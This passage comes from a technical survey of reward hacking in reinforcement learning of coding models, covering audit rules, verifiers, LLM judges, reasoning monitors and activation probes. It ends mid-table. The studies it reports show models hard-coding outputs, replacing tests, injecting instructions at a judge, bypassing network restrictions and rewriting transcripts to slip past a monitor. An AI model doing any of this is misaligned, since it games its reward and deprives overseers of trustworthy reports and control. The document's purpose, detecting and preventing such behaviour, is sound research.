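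Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoid this problem in *Audit the group, not the patch*, an October 2026 blog post that Li and colleagues discuss. Their method calculates the normalized advantages before and after a full audit of a group, then scales up the difference:

Âᵢ = Aᵢ(weak) + (Z / q) · (Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(weak))

Here q is the probability of auditing the group, and Z is 1 if the audit happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because the weighting comes after normalization, the expected advantage equals the advantage under a full audit.

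### What happened in training

Li and colleagues tested the audit rules on Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Countdown-Code*. All runs started from checkpoints where about a quarter of rollouts were hacks and continued for 40 steps. Training used only the strong-verifier labels within each rule's budget.

In the LeetCode runs, the audit budget was 33% of passes, and a caught hack received a reward of −2.5. The table covers three runs per rule and one run without audits.

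| Audit rule | Hack rate in the last ten steps | Strong checks used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Random groups | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Random single passes | 45.6% to 55.8% | about 2,650 |
| No audits | 53.4% | 0 |

Auditing groups with low pass rates first removed hacking within about ten steps. It also required fewer audits as training went on, because fewer solutions passed once the hacks had disappeared. On held-out problems, models trained this way hacked at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 49% to 62% for models trained with random group audits.

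Accuracy on held-out LeetCode problems did not detectably differ between the two rules. This is only weak evidence that audits have no side effects, since that accuracy hardly changed even when hacking was widespread. *Countdown-Code* gives a clearer comparison.

| Audit rule in *Countdown-Code* | Late hack rate | Strong checks | Held-out accuracy, in points relative to auditing low-pass groups first |
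|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | below 1% | 1,393 to 1,403 | 0 |
| Random groups (one run) | 50.1% | 2,368 | −5.3 |
| Weighted single passes, centered advantages | below 1% | 1,225 to 1,355 | −11.8 to −6.1 |
| Sakib and colleagues' group correction | 0.4% to 2.2% | 1,429 in one run | −11.5 to −8.0 |
| Every pass | below 2% | 4,931 to 5,089 | −2.2 to +2.1 |

The two weighted methods nearly eliminated hacking but made the models worse at the puzzles. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to noise and to how the methods allocate audits, though they could not identify which part of the noise is responsible. The methods' target can't be the cause, because a full audit has the same target and didn't lower accuracy by nearly as much.

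### Low budgets and late starts

Auditing 20% of passes was still enough in the LeetCode environment, with late hack rates of 0.1% and 0.3% in two runs. At 10%, hacking persisted at rates of 40% and 45%. Multiplying the audited groups' advantage changes by 3.1 made 10% enough, with a late hack rate of 0.04% from only 456 checks, but this was a single run.

Starting audits earlier also seems to help. When Li and colleagues started at step 120 instead of step 80, with a 20% audit budget, the hacking rate late in training was 31%. By step 120, hacks may have spread to groups where most rollouts pass, which this rule audits last. They saw such a shift in runs where caught hacks received a reward of 0.5. In those runs, the share of hacks found in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%.

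Developers can test a planned audit rule before using it. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts at each run's starting checkpoint to calculate the hack mass that the rule would leave. A negative value predicted that hacking would fall below 2%, and a positive value that it would stay at 10% or more. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded it in advance for 16 of those 39, and it was right for 13 of them. The other three ended between the two thresholds.

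This is a useful check, but many of the 39 runs repeat a design with a different random seed, and the researchers did not compare the method with a simpler predictor. The size of the hack mass was also a poor guide to which rule was better. A more flexible rule produced a more negative hack mass than auditing low-pass groups first, but it ended with more hacking (48% against 31%).

### Auditing to reduce noise

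Sakib and colleagues recommend the opposite order, giving priority to groups with more passes. Their aim is to estimate the full-audit update with as little variance as possible, and they tested this on a fixed set of software-engineering rollouts without training a model. In their group correction, the variance of each advantage is

((1 − q) / q) · (Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(weak))²

so audits reduce variance most where a full audit would change the advantages most. Which groups those are depends on the data. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce this variance in *Countdown-Code*, groups with fewer passes got the higher probabilities. Held-out accuracy rose 6.8 points above that of the uniform group correction and came within 1.2 points of auditing low-pass groups first.

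That was one run, and setting the probabilities required strong checks on 5,250 passes beyond the training budget of 1,498. The evidence favours checking low-pass groups first to stop a hack that is already spreading, since Sakib and colleagues have no training results for the opposite order.

### Sparse verification on arithmetic

Random checks worked better in an arithmetic experiment in Wang's *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A small Qwen model solved integer expressions after seeing a suggested answer that was correct 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a learned estimate of correctness, and the other half from agreeing with the suggestion. When trained on this proxy alone, the model learned to copy the suggestion almost every time, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%.

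Wang then checked a random 5% of responses and used the reward

R = g + V(Y − g) / p

where g is the estimated reward, Y is the verified result, p is the probability of a check, and V is 1 for a checked response and 0 otherwise. An unchecked response earns the estimate, while a checked one gets a correction 20 times the size of the estimate's error. On average, this equals the verified result, and a more accurate g makes it less noisy.

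The best version of g reached 98.1% accuracy with 1,288 checks during training, compared with 98.2% when all 25,600 responses were verified. However, fitting the correctness estimate had already taken 4,096 verified responses, so the total was 5,384, or about a fifth of full verification. A simpler method, which set g to zero and needed no setup labels, reached 97.5% with 1,288 checks but learned more slowly.

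Merely replacing the proxy with the verified result on checked responses did not work. Accuracy ended at 32% when 5% of responses were checked and at 45% when 20% were, because copying still received a higher average reward. Random audits that give a caught hack a reward of 0.5 have the same weakness.

Wang's training method compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weighting stays unbiased. Noise did little lasting harm here, unlike in *Countdown-Code*, but the models and tasks differ too much to say why. The arithmetic verifier only had to compare integers, which makes this an easy case.

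Moya and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and correct the update. Their method uses audited hacks to estimate which direction in weight space makes hacking more likely. It removes the part of that direction that would change the overall pass rate, then moves the weights in the opposite direction to what remains. In their digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, training ended at 97.2% when they audited every passing solution and at 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

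The method did much worse in *Countdown-Code*, where Li and colleagues report that the original form ruined the model within one step and an adapted version ended with a hack rate of 64.8%. The original guarantees don't apply to the adapted version, so this result doesn't refute the theory. Moya and colleagues warn that rare audits can give a noisy estimate of the direction.

### When each check takes an agent or a person

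Li and colleagues' strong verifiers were easy to run, so the audit budgets in their experiments were artificial. On repository tasks, an audit may require an agent to build the project and write new tests. Auditing whole groups helps here because every rollout in a group attempts the same task. An agent could write tests for one suspicious pass and run them on all the others in its group with little extra work, as Yao and colleagues did with benchmark solutions.

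*Avalon-M1* instead chooses sessions for detailed audits by their scores. Every one to three days, it scans 10,000 to 100,000 sessions from 147 environments for warning signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files. For the three best-scoring sessions in each environment, it also reconstructs the submitted work from the edit history and checks what it does. This makes sense when rewards are graded, but with pass-or-fail rewards all passes tie, so the number of passes in the group is more informative.

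### When the strong verifier is wrong

All these methods depend on a reliable strong verifier, but real verifiers can accept buggy programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined the official hidden tests for programming-contest problems, which many people treat as definitive. One agent, Codex, found 589 confirmed cases in which these tests had accepted a buggy program.

Models can also learn to exploit a stronger verifier. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes training runs in which a language model judged part of each answer. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass answers that should have failed. Adding a style check stopped the exploit.

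Audits can make such a blind spot worse, because penalizing the hacks that the strong verifier catches can increase the advantage of a hack it misses. In the group of 4 hacks and 12 failures, suppose that the verifier catches three hacks but misses the fourth. With the reflected penalty, the mean reward falls to −0.125, and the missed hack's advantage rises from 1.68 to 2.25.

Wrongly rejecting an honest solution is also harmful, especially in the groups that Li and colleagues audit first. If a correct program is the only pass among 16 rollouts, a false rejection changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. Training then pushes the model away from what may be its only solution to a hard task. Giving the program a reward of 0.5 instead would reduce its advantage to zero, which is less harmful.

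Chuyifei Zhang's audit of MBPP solutions showed that false rejections can be common. Zhang also points out that a faulty test makes the same mistake on every attempt, so its errors don't average out over training as random ones would. Before applying a reflected penalty to a lone pass, it seems wise to confirm the failure with another check, and to assign a reward of b if the two checks disagree.

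Once the strong verifier affects the reward, developers can no longer use it as the protected measure of the gap, so they also need to audit a small random sample of solutions with a separate check that never affects training.

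## Detecting hacks by reading code, actions and reasoning

An audit doesn't show how a program got its reward, and it misses copied solutions that work, so developers also need monitors that look for the hack itself. A language model takes much more compute to run than a text search, so it makes sense to run simple checks like text searches on every rollout and use language models on fewer.

| Check | What it examines | Which rollouts |
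|---|---|---|
| File-change rules and static checks | Protected files, known patterns in code and commands | All |
| Language-model judge on the code | Task, tests and final program | All that pass |
| Language-model judge on the transcript | The above, plus actions and reasoning | Flagged rollouts and a random sample |
| Human review | Everything | Disputed cases and a small random sample |

### Rules and static checks

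A file-change rule compares the protected files before and after a rollout and flags any difference. A static check searches the submitted code without running it, for example for a second definition of the test function or an attempt to open the file of expected outputs. Both take little enough compute to run on failed rollouts too, where unsuccessful hacking attempts may give an early warning.

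A changed test file doesn't prove that the agent gained anything. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and most of the test cases. Only Google's Gemini CLI changed the test files. In at least five cases it deleted the script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and once it removed a time limit from the script. All of these programs were correct. The agents that hard-coded answers left the test files alone, so checking for changed test files would have missed them.

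Rules also cover only the hacks that developers have thought of. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an OpenAI training run in which agents could not edit the tests or the testing framework. Some agents instead modified other libraries that the tests depended on, which had the same effect.

Rules become much more useful once someone understands a hack, because a precise search pattern can then find it in every saved rollout. Counting the matches gives the hack rate at each training step and shows when the hack began.

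### Judges that read the finished program

A language-model judge can recognize a hack that nobody has written a rule for. Gabor and colleagues gave their judges the problem and the final program, and asked them to classify the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic might solve small inputs properly and return a fixed answer for large ones. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the results of withheld tests, and a person reviewed the 27 cases that looked suspicious.

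The withheld tests were a mediocre detector. Of 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one, seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every test, including the withheld ones.

The judges did better. The researchers counted 12 hacks among 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 flagged 10 of the 12 (83% recall) and wrongly flagged three other submissions, a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

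Twelve hacks are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably, since two misses out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. GPT-4.1 and an old Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on problems with sound tests, but the paper's percentages imply that only about four of the 12 hacks were on such problems. The researchers only spot-checked the submissions that nothing had flagged, so every judge may have missed more hacks.

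Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem that had an incorrect test case. The judges did not have the tests, so a program written to satisfy the faulty case could look like an honest mistake. Giving the judges the tests should help in such cases and would also make hard-coded outputs easier to recognize.

Developers need to decide in advance whether heuristics count as hacks. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude's runs as hacks, but 25.3% as either hacks or heuristics. Because training also reinforces heuristics that pass tests covering few cases, it seems best to log them under a separate label.

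A judge also reads text that the agent wrote, so the agent can try to influence the verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports fewer than ten such attempts by an earlier version of the model during internal use. In one of them, the model added instructions aimed at the judge after the judge had repeatedly rejected its code. Anthropic thinks this attempt would have fooled few models.

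### Comparing several rollouts

Judges seem to find hacks more easily when they can compare rollouts. Deshpande and colleagues tested six models on TRACE's 517 transcripts, 249 of them benign. The models judged transcripts either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 scored highest in both settings, with 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups.

The paper sometimes presents 63% as the share of hacks found, but the metric is a macro F1 score. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

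F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro version calculates this once for hacks and once for benign transcripts, then averages the two. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A judge that raised no false alarms but found only one hack in eight could score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved roughly like this when it judged transcripts singly, with perfect precision and very low recall. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged them in groups of ten.

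GRPO already produces groups of rollouts on the same task, so this comparison would be easy to add to a training run, but it may stop working as hacking spreads. The judges were better at naming the type of hack when 90% of a group was benign than when 25% was. Once most rollouts in a group are hacks, a developer could add a few from an early checkpoint on the same task, so that the judge still has benign rollouts for comparison.

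Of the hacks they detected, the judges named the right type for 60% to 95% of those involving the tests, but for at most 40% of those involving leaked information or misused tools. Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 transcripts per model to see why judges failed. Some judges excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or because the agent had admitted taking a shortcut. The instructions to a judge should therefore make clear that neither makes a hack an honest solution.

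Adding a second judge may help less than expected. The three best models agreed with each other on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as repeated runs of a single model agreed (90.1%), so their mistakes probably overlap a good deal.

TRACE's scores also poorly predict how well detectors would work in a real training run, because Claude was prompted to produce subtle hacks, while many hacks in training are blatant.

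### Reading actions and reasoning

A judge that reads the full transcript sees every command and its output, and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting. It can therefore also catch copied solutions and invented results, which the final program may not reveal.

Baker and colleagues measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect hacks. They used GPT-4o, either with or without access to the reasoning, to monitor a model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 while it trained on coding tasks. During training, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused tests to be skipped.

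| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The researchers used simple text searches for the two hacks as the ground truth. This makes the precision figures too low, because a flag on any other real hack counted as an error, and it limits the recall figures to two blatant hacks. A text search could catch both once people knew about them, so the monitor was more useful for discovering hacks than for counting them. It found the skipped tests before the staff did and flagged rarer exploits that worked on only a few tasks.

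Both models are long out of date, but the results showed that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one, as long as the stronger one wrote down what it was doing.

In a separate experiment with a less advanced agent, a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning became more accurate as training went on, and its recall approached 100%. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the agent hacking more openly. The monitor was therefore weakest early in training, when a warning would have been most useful. This is consistent with EleutherAI's fine-tuning study, in which the reasoning behind most early hacks looked ordinary.

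### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Write h for the share of rollouts that are hacks, r for the monitor's recall and f for its false-alarm rate. Then

precision = h·r / (h·r + (1 − h)·f)

Suppose that 1% of rollouts are hacks, and that the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A training step with 25,000 rollouts, about the size of Xiaomi's, would contain 250 hacks. The monitor would catch 225 of them and wrongly flag 495 other rollouts, so only 31% of its 720 flags would be correct.

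| Share of rollouts that are hacks | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% |

Real monitors can have similar problems. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. They also report that METR's judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. At these rates, only about 30% of the runs the judge flagged would actually contain reward hacking.

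When hacks are rare, lowering a detector's false-alarm rate improves precision much more than raising its recall. At a hack rate of 1%, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate and 31% precision would reach only 34% precision with perfect recall. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.2% instead would raise precision to 82%.

A second check on the flagged rollouts can raise precision. If it confirms 90% of the real hacks and clears 95% of the false alarms, about 203 hacks and 25 honest rollouts remain, so precision rises to 89%, while overall recall falls to 81%. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which two language-model judges probably don't. Running a protected test suite or examining the file history would be a better second check than asking a similar model.

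The raw flag rate is also a misleading estimate of the hack rate. In the example above, the monitor flags 2.9% of rollouts, nearly three times the true rate. If F is the flag rate, a developer can correct for the monitor's errors with

h = (F − f) / (r − f)

This gives the right answer of 1%, but only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate f precisely. A developer who thought f was 2.5% when it was 2% would get an estimate of about 0.4%. Both f and r can change during training as the model's code and writing style change, so developers have to measure them again from time to time.

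### What people should review

Human reviewers can't read 720 flags per training step, so they should read the cases where checks disagree and a random sample of flags. The random sample gives a direct estimate of precision.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed hacks are among the unflagged rollouts. In the same example, 25 hacks remain among 24,280 unflagged rollouts, so a reviewer who reads 300 of these at random has a 73% chance of finding none. A more practical method is to insert known hacks into the monitor's input and count how many it flags. This measures recall only on known hacks, so reviewers should still read some unflagged rollouts.

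Even expert reviewers don't always agree. In Deshpande and colleagues' study, the three software engineers who checked TRACE had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether a transcript contained a hack. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. It makes sense to have two people label disputed cases separately, and to leave a case out of the monitor's test set if they can't agree.

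### Reviewing a production run

Anthropic used language models to review Mythos Preview's training. The company says it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the run. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized each one in stages and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip part of the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 90% chance of seeing no successful case. The review also flagged about 0.2% of episodes in which the model expanded its access after being blocked, for instance by recovering information deliberately hidden from it. Some of these flags may be false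 alarms, and a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would account for half of them.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of one key component of the monitoring system on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough for the company to treat them as a severe issue if they appeared in training. This is a share of the hacks tested, so the component wouldn't necessarily flag 90% of hacked rollouts. Detecting some cases of a spreading hack may be enough to alert the developers.

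The component failed to detect these hacks reliably:

- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor dismissed as inefficient.
- The model did only the part of the task that would be graded, or looked for easy points.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.
- The training prompt had described the hack as permissible, so the monitor did not flag it.

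The last failure is easy to fix, because the developer can tell the monitor to ignore such permission. An agent that does only the graded part of a task is harder to detect, because each step may look like ordinary work. A judge would need a list of the task's requirements to notice what is missing.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model was then given up to ten rounds with five variants each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Repeated attempts to get past a monitor are a more realistic concern for a developer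 who includes its verdict in the reward.

### Finding when hacking began

When reviewers discover a hack late in a run, they need to know when it started. If they can describe it precisely, they can search the saved rollouts for it. This is harder when the hack is a gradual change in style or content, because a single rollout may look normal.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built RHDA, an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It compares early and late outputs and forms a hypothesis about what the model is exploiting. It then measures how common the suspected exploit is at different training steps to narrow down when it began. RHDA sees the prompts, outputs, scores and grading criteria, but not the true quality of the answers.

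The researchers tested it in CHERRL, an environment with a known flaw in the reward. One language model grades each answer, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The tasks were instruction following and health questions, with no coding. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings.

Because the researchers knew the bonus, they could calculate a reference onset for each of the six runs. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had crossed their thresholds. They used the most common result as the reference onset.

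| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in the detected runs |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 steps |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 steps |
| Monitor reading the reasoning at each step | 3 of 6 | 217 steps |

The best version of RHDA estimated the onset of hacking with an error of 4 to 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps in the sixth. In that run, hacking grew slowly, and the 12 threshold pairs gave onsets from step 301 to step 443. RHDA's estimate of step 383 falls within that range, so much of the apparent error comes from the difficulty of defining a single onset.

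The fixed monitor scored each step separately, so it could not detect a gradual drift. Wang and colleagues' comparison only includes runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure how often RHDA would flag a run without hacking. It is also unclear how well RHDA would work on coding logs, where rollouts are much longer, though its strategy of comparing early and late rollouts on similar tasks should carry over.

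### Hacks that leave no trace in the reasoning

A model needs to write down its reasoning only when the hack is too complicated to carry out without it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied three non-coding tasks with hacks simple enough to need no written reasoning. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward for following it. Biddulph and Carroll trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hack. Models that frequently hacked did not consistently mention the hack, and when they did, it was usually in passing.

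Biddulph and Carroll suggest a way to expose such hacks. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions to increase its reward, using past attempts and their scores, while the model's weights stay fixed. If a hack increases reward, the rewritten instructions tend to describe it in plain language. These instructions revealed hacks more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did.

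Developers could run this method on an environment before training, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls. They could also show the second model some high-scoring rollouts from a suspicious run and read the instructions it writes to reproduce them. However, most of the experiments involved explicit requests for reward hacks, and in two of the three tasks no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The instructions may also omit a hack that the original model already uses without being told.

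The reasoning can also omit other influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), an irrelevant remark in the prompt changed the choices of seven reasoning models. On everyday decisions, such as which flight to book, a monitor detected the influence in 62% of the changed choices when the prompt told the model to act on the remark and hide it, but in only 16% when the remark was just an aside.

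In coding tasks, where the remark affected which software library the model chose, detection was above 90% in both cases. But detection fell to 57% when the system prompt told the model to treat non-engineering context as background noise. An instruction meant to keep reasoning focused may therefore make the monitor less effective without changing the model's behaviour.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tried the coding test on checkpoints from earlier reward-hacking runs. Detection stayed between 88% and 94% for GPT-OSS but declined over training for OLMo, another open model. The researchers call these results illustrative because they had few checkpoints and small samples. The test measured influences on the choice of library, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning revealed the hacks themselves.

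There is more reason to trust a model's reasoning when a coding hack is complicated. Anthropic argues that if a subject never appears in Mythos Preview's reasoning, the model probably isn't working through it in many steps. An exploit that requires searching the file system and adapting to errors would be hard to carry out without working through it, and its commands would appear in the transcript in any case. A simple hack such as replacing the test function needs little reasoning, but a static check can find it in the code.

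The hardest hacks to detect are simple ones that look like normal programming, such as implementing only the features that the tests cover. The code contains no suspicious command, and the reasoning may describe only the next feature. Anthropic needed tools that examine the model's internal states to find a few training episodes in which Mythos Preview appeared to be considering how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

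## Detecting hacks from internal states and reasoning effort

Developers can look for hacks that leave little trace in the code or written reasoning by examining the model's internal activations, or by measuring how much of its reasoning it needed to earn the reward.

### From an internal state to a score

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before predicting the next token. The list at a given layer and token is called an internal state, or activation. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each state contains 4,096 numbers.

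A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

u = w · h + b

Here h is the state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The logistic function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts u to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually choose the weights by fitting the probe to states from labelled examples of hacks and honest work. A cruder method, the difference of means, sets w to the average state for hacks minus the average state for honest work.

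Probes take little computing power because they use states the model has already produced, whereas a language-model judge has to process the rollout again. But a high probe score only means that a state resembles the examples labelled as hacks, so a probe depends heavily on its labels.

### Labelling attempts as well as successes

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 labelled rollouts in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming-contest problems in up to three turns. In one version of the environment, the model could edit the test file. In the other, the file was read-only, but the model could still hard-code the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the rollouts, and a rule labelled the rest honest because they had failed the visible tests without changing them. A human reviewer agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

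The main label marks any attempted shortcut, even if it fails, as when an agent deletes one failing test and then fails another. A second label marks only successful shortcuts, which pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. Among the editable-test rollouts held out for evaluation, 2,478 contained an attempted shortcut, but only 333 contained a successful one.

To compare the labels, Jiang and colleagues used the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest rollout:

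AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a probe couldn't score well just by recognizing which problems the model is more likely to cheat on.

On editable-test problems, probes trained only on successful hacks had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting attempts. Most ranked attempts below honest work, presumably because they were trained with failed attempts as negative examples. Probes trained on attempts had AUCs of 0.96 or higher. The gap remained when both kinds of probe had the same number of positive examples. On read-only problems, the choice of label mattered much less.

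Labelling attempts made these probes worse at picking out successes (0.72 to 0.82, against 0.88 to 0.99), so a developer who wants to know the hack rate should combine the probe's flags with the test results.

### How accurate HackTrace is

HackTrace's main probe scores every token in the final turn and averages the eight highest scores, so a short suspicious passage is enough to raise an alarm. The combined detector adds two other summaries of the internal states and 22 features of the final files, such as whether the code contains an expected output.

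| Detector | Per-problem AUC | Shortcuts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and test features only | 0.985 | 75% | 1.2 ms |
| Main probe only | 0.987 | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| Combined | 0.997 | 99% | 8.4 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 91% | 30.8 ms |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.785 | 68% | 35.7 ms |

The self-report probe examines the model's state after the researchers append a question about whether it responded truthfully, along with the answer "Yes". This requires another pass through the model. The combined detector needs no extra pass and takes 8.4 ms, about a third of the time Qwen3-8B takes to generate one token.

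The third column matters more for a training run than the AUC, because a monitor normally uses one threshold for every problem. The probe and the code features have almost the same AUC, but the probe catches many more shortcuts at a common threshold. The code features do better on editable tests alone, catching 93% of shortcuts compared with the probe's 71%, so combining the two detectors helps.

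The main weakness of the dataset is that its prompts invited cheating. The model was told in one prompt to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and in the other that hard-coding counted as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission from the read-only prompt, only 37 of 4,000 rollouts (0.9%) contained shortcuts. The main probe, with its threshold unchanged, detected 73% of them and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of honest rollouts. This is encouraging, but 37 cases give only a rough estimate of the detection rate.

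Removing the phrase from the editable-test prompt did not reduce cheating, and the model took a shortcut in 19.5% of rollouts. It could still edit the tests, and the prompt still described passing them as the model's only goal.

Many of the shortcuts were also easy to recognize, since 93% of the programs with shortcuts in the read-only evaluation set mentioned them in a comment. But an alternative HackTrace probe had an AUC of 0.98 on later training rollouts that contained none of the obvious words.

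### Using HackTrace as a penalty

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in the read-only environment, again with the prompt that permitted hard-coding. The reward was

r = R − λψ

where R is 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the probe's score, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

If the penalty weight λ is small, hacking can still be rewarded even when the probe works. In runs with λ = 0.5, the average probe score was 0.88 for successful hacks and 0.16 for failures. A hack therefore received an average reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, and a failure received −0.08. Hacks made up about 81% of passes, the same as without a penalty. With λ = 10 and the same scores, a hack would receive −7.8, which is lower than the −1.6 for a failure.

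The table shows results on held-out problems with λ = 10.

| Penalty based on | Hacks among passes, steps 20–120 | Honest passes per attempt, steps 20–120 | Hacks among passes, steps 140–240 | Honest passes per attempt, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.1% | 8.3% | not run | not run |
| Main probe | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Code and test features | 2.5% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
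| Word frequencies | 4.7% | 29.0% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

The model learned to evade the word-frequency detector by leaving out revealing comments. By the end of training, the detector scored 339 of 344 hacks below 0.5, while a HackTrace probe not used in the reward flagged 96% of them. But the penalty based on code features continued to work and kept more honest passes than the main probe did. In this environment, where hard-coded outputs are visible in the program, developers didn't need internal states to suppress hacking.

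A penalty can also do harm through false alarms. One self-report probe was fitted before the researchers found that 8,413 shortcut labels were missing. It deducted about 2 points on average from honest passing programs, although a pass earned only 1. The share of empty submissions rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Refitting the probe with complete labels prevented this collapse. Logging the average penalty on honest rollouts would be sensible, since a low hack rate can also mean that the model has stopped submitting code.

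### A shortcut direction from everyday sentences

Labelling thousands of rollouts may not be necessary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a probe from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. In one pair, the first sentence plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because a metric counts closures, while the second plans to fix the underlying problem. The average difference between the paired states gives a shortcut direction:

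d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

A rollout's score, s = h · d, measures how far its state h points in the direction d. The researchers trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode puzzles and let them replace the test function. The shortcut direction distinguished hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

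These runs also show why failed attempts are worth detecting. From the start, both models tried to replace the tests, but they mostly failed because their programs didn't pass the replacement tests either. They went back to solving puzzles for about 15 steps, then returned to hacking with tests that checked nothing. A log of only successful hacks would have missed most of the early attempts.

Wu and Tang used the score in a method they call Advantage Modification, which lowers the reward of suspicious rollouts before GRPO calculates their advantages. It first expresses each score as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean. Rollouts with a negative z keep their full reward. For the others, the paper tests two penalties:

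additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r · (1 − ασ(z))

Both main experiments used α = 2. If a hack earns 3.5 and scores one standard deviation above the mean, the additive penalty lowers its reward to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails. The multiplicative penalty lowers it to 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. This difference probably helps explain why the multiplicative version worked better.

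| Training condition | Phi-4-mini hack rate | Phi-4-mini puzzles solved | Llama-3.2-3B hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
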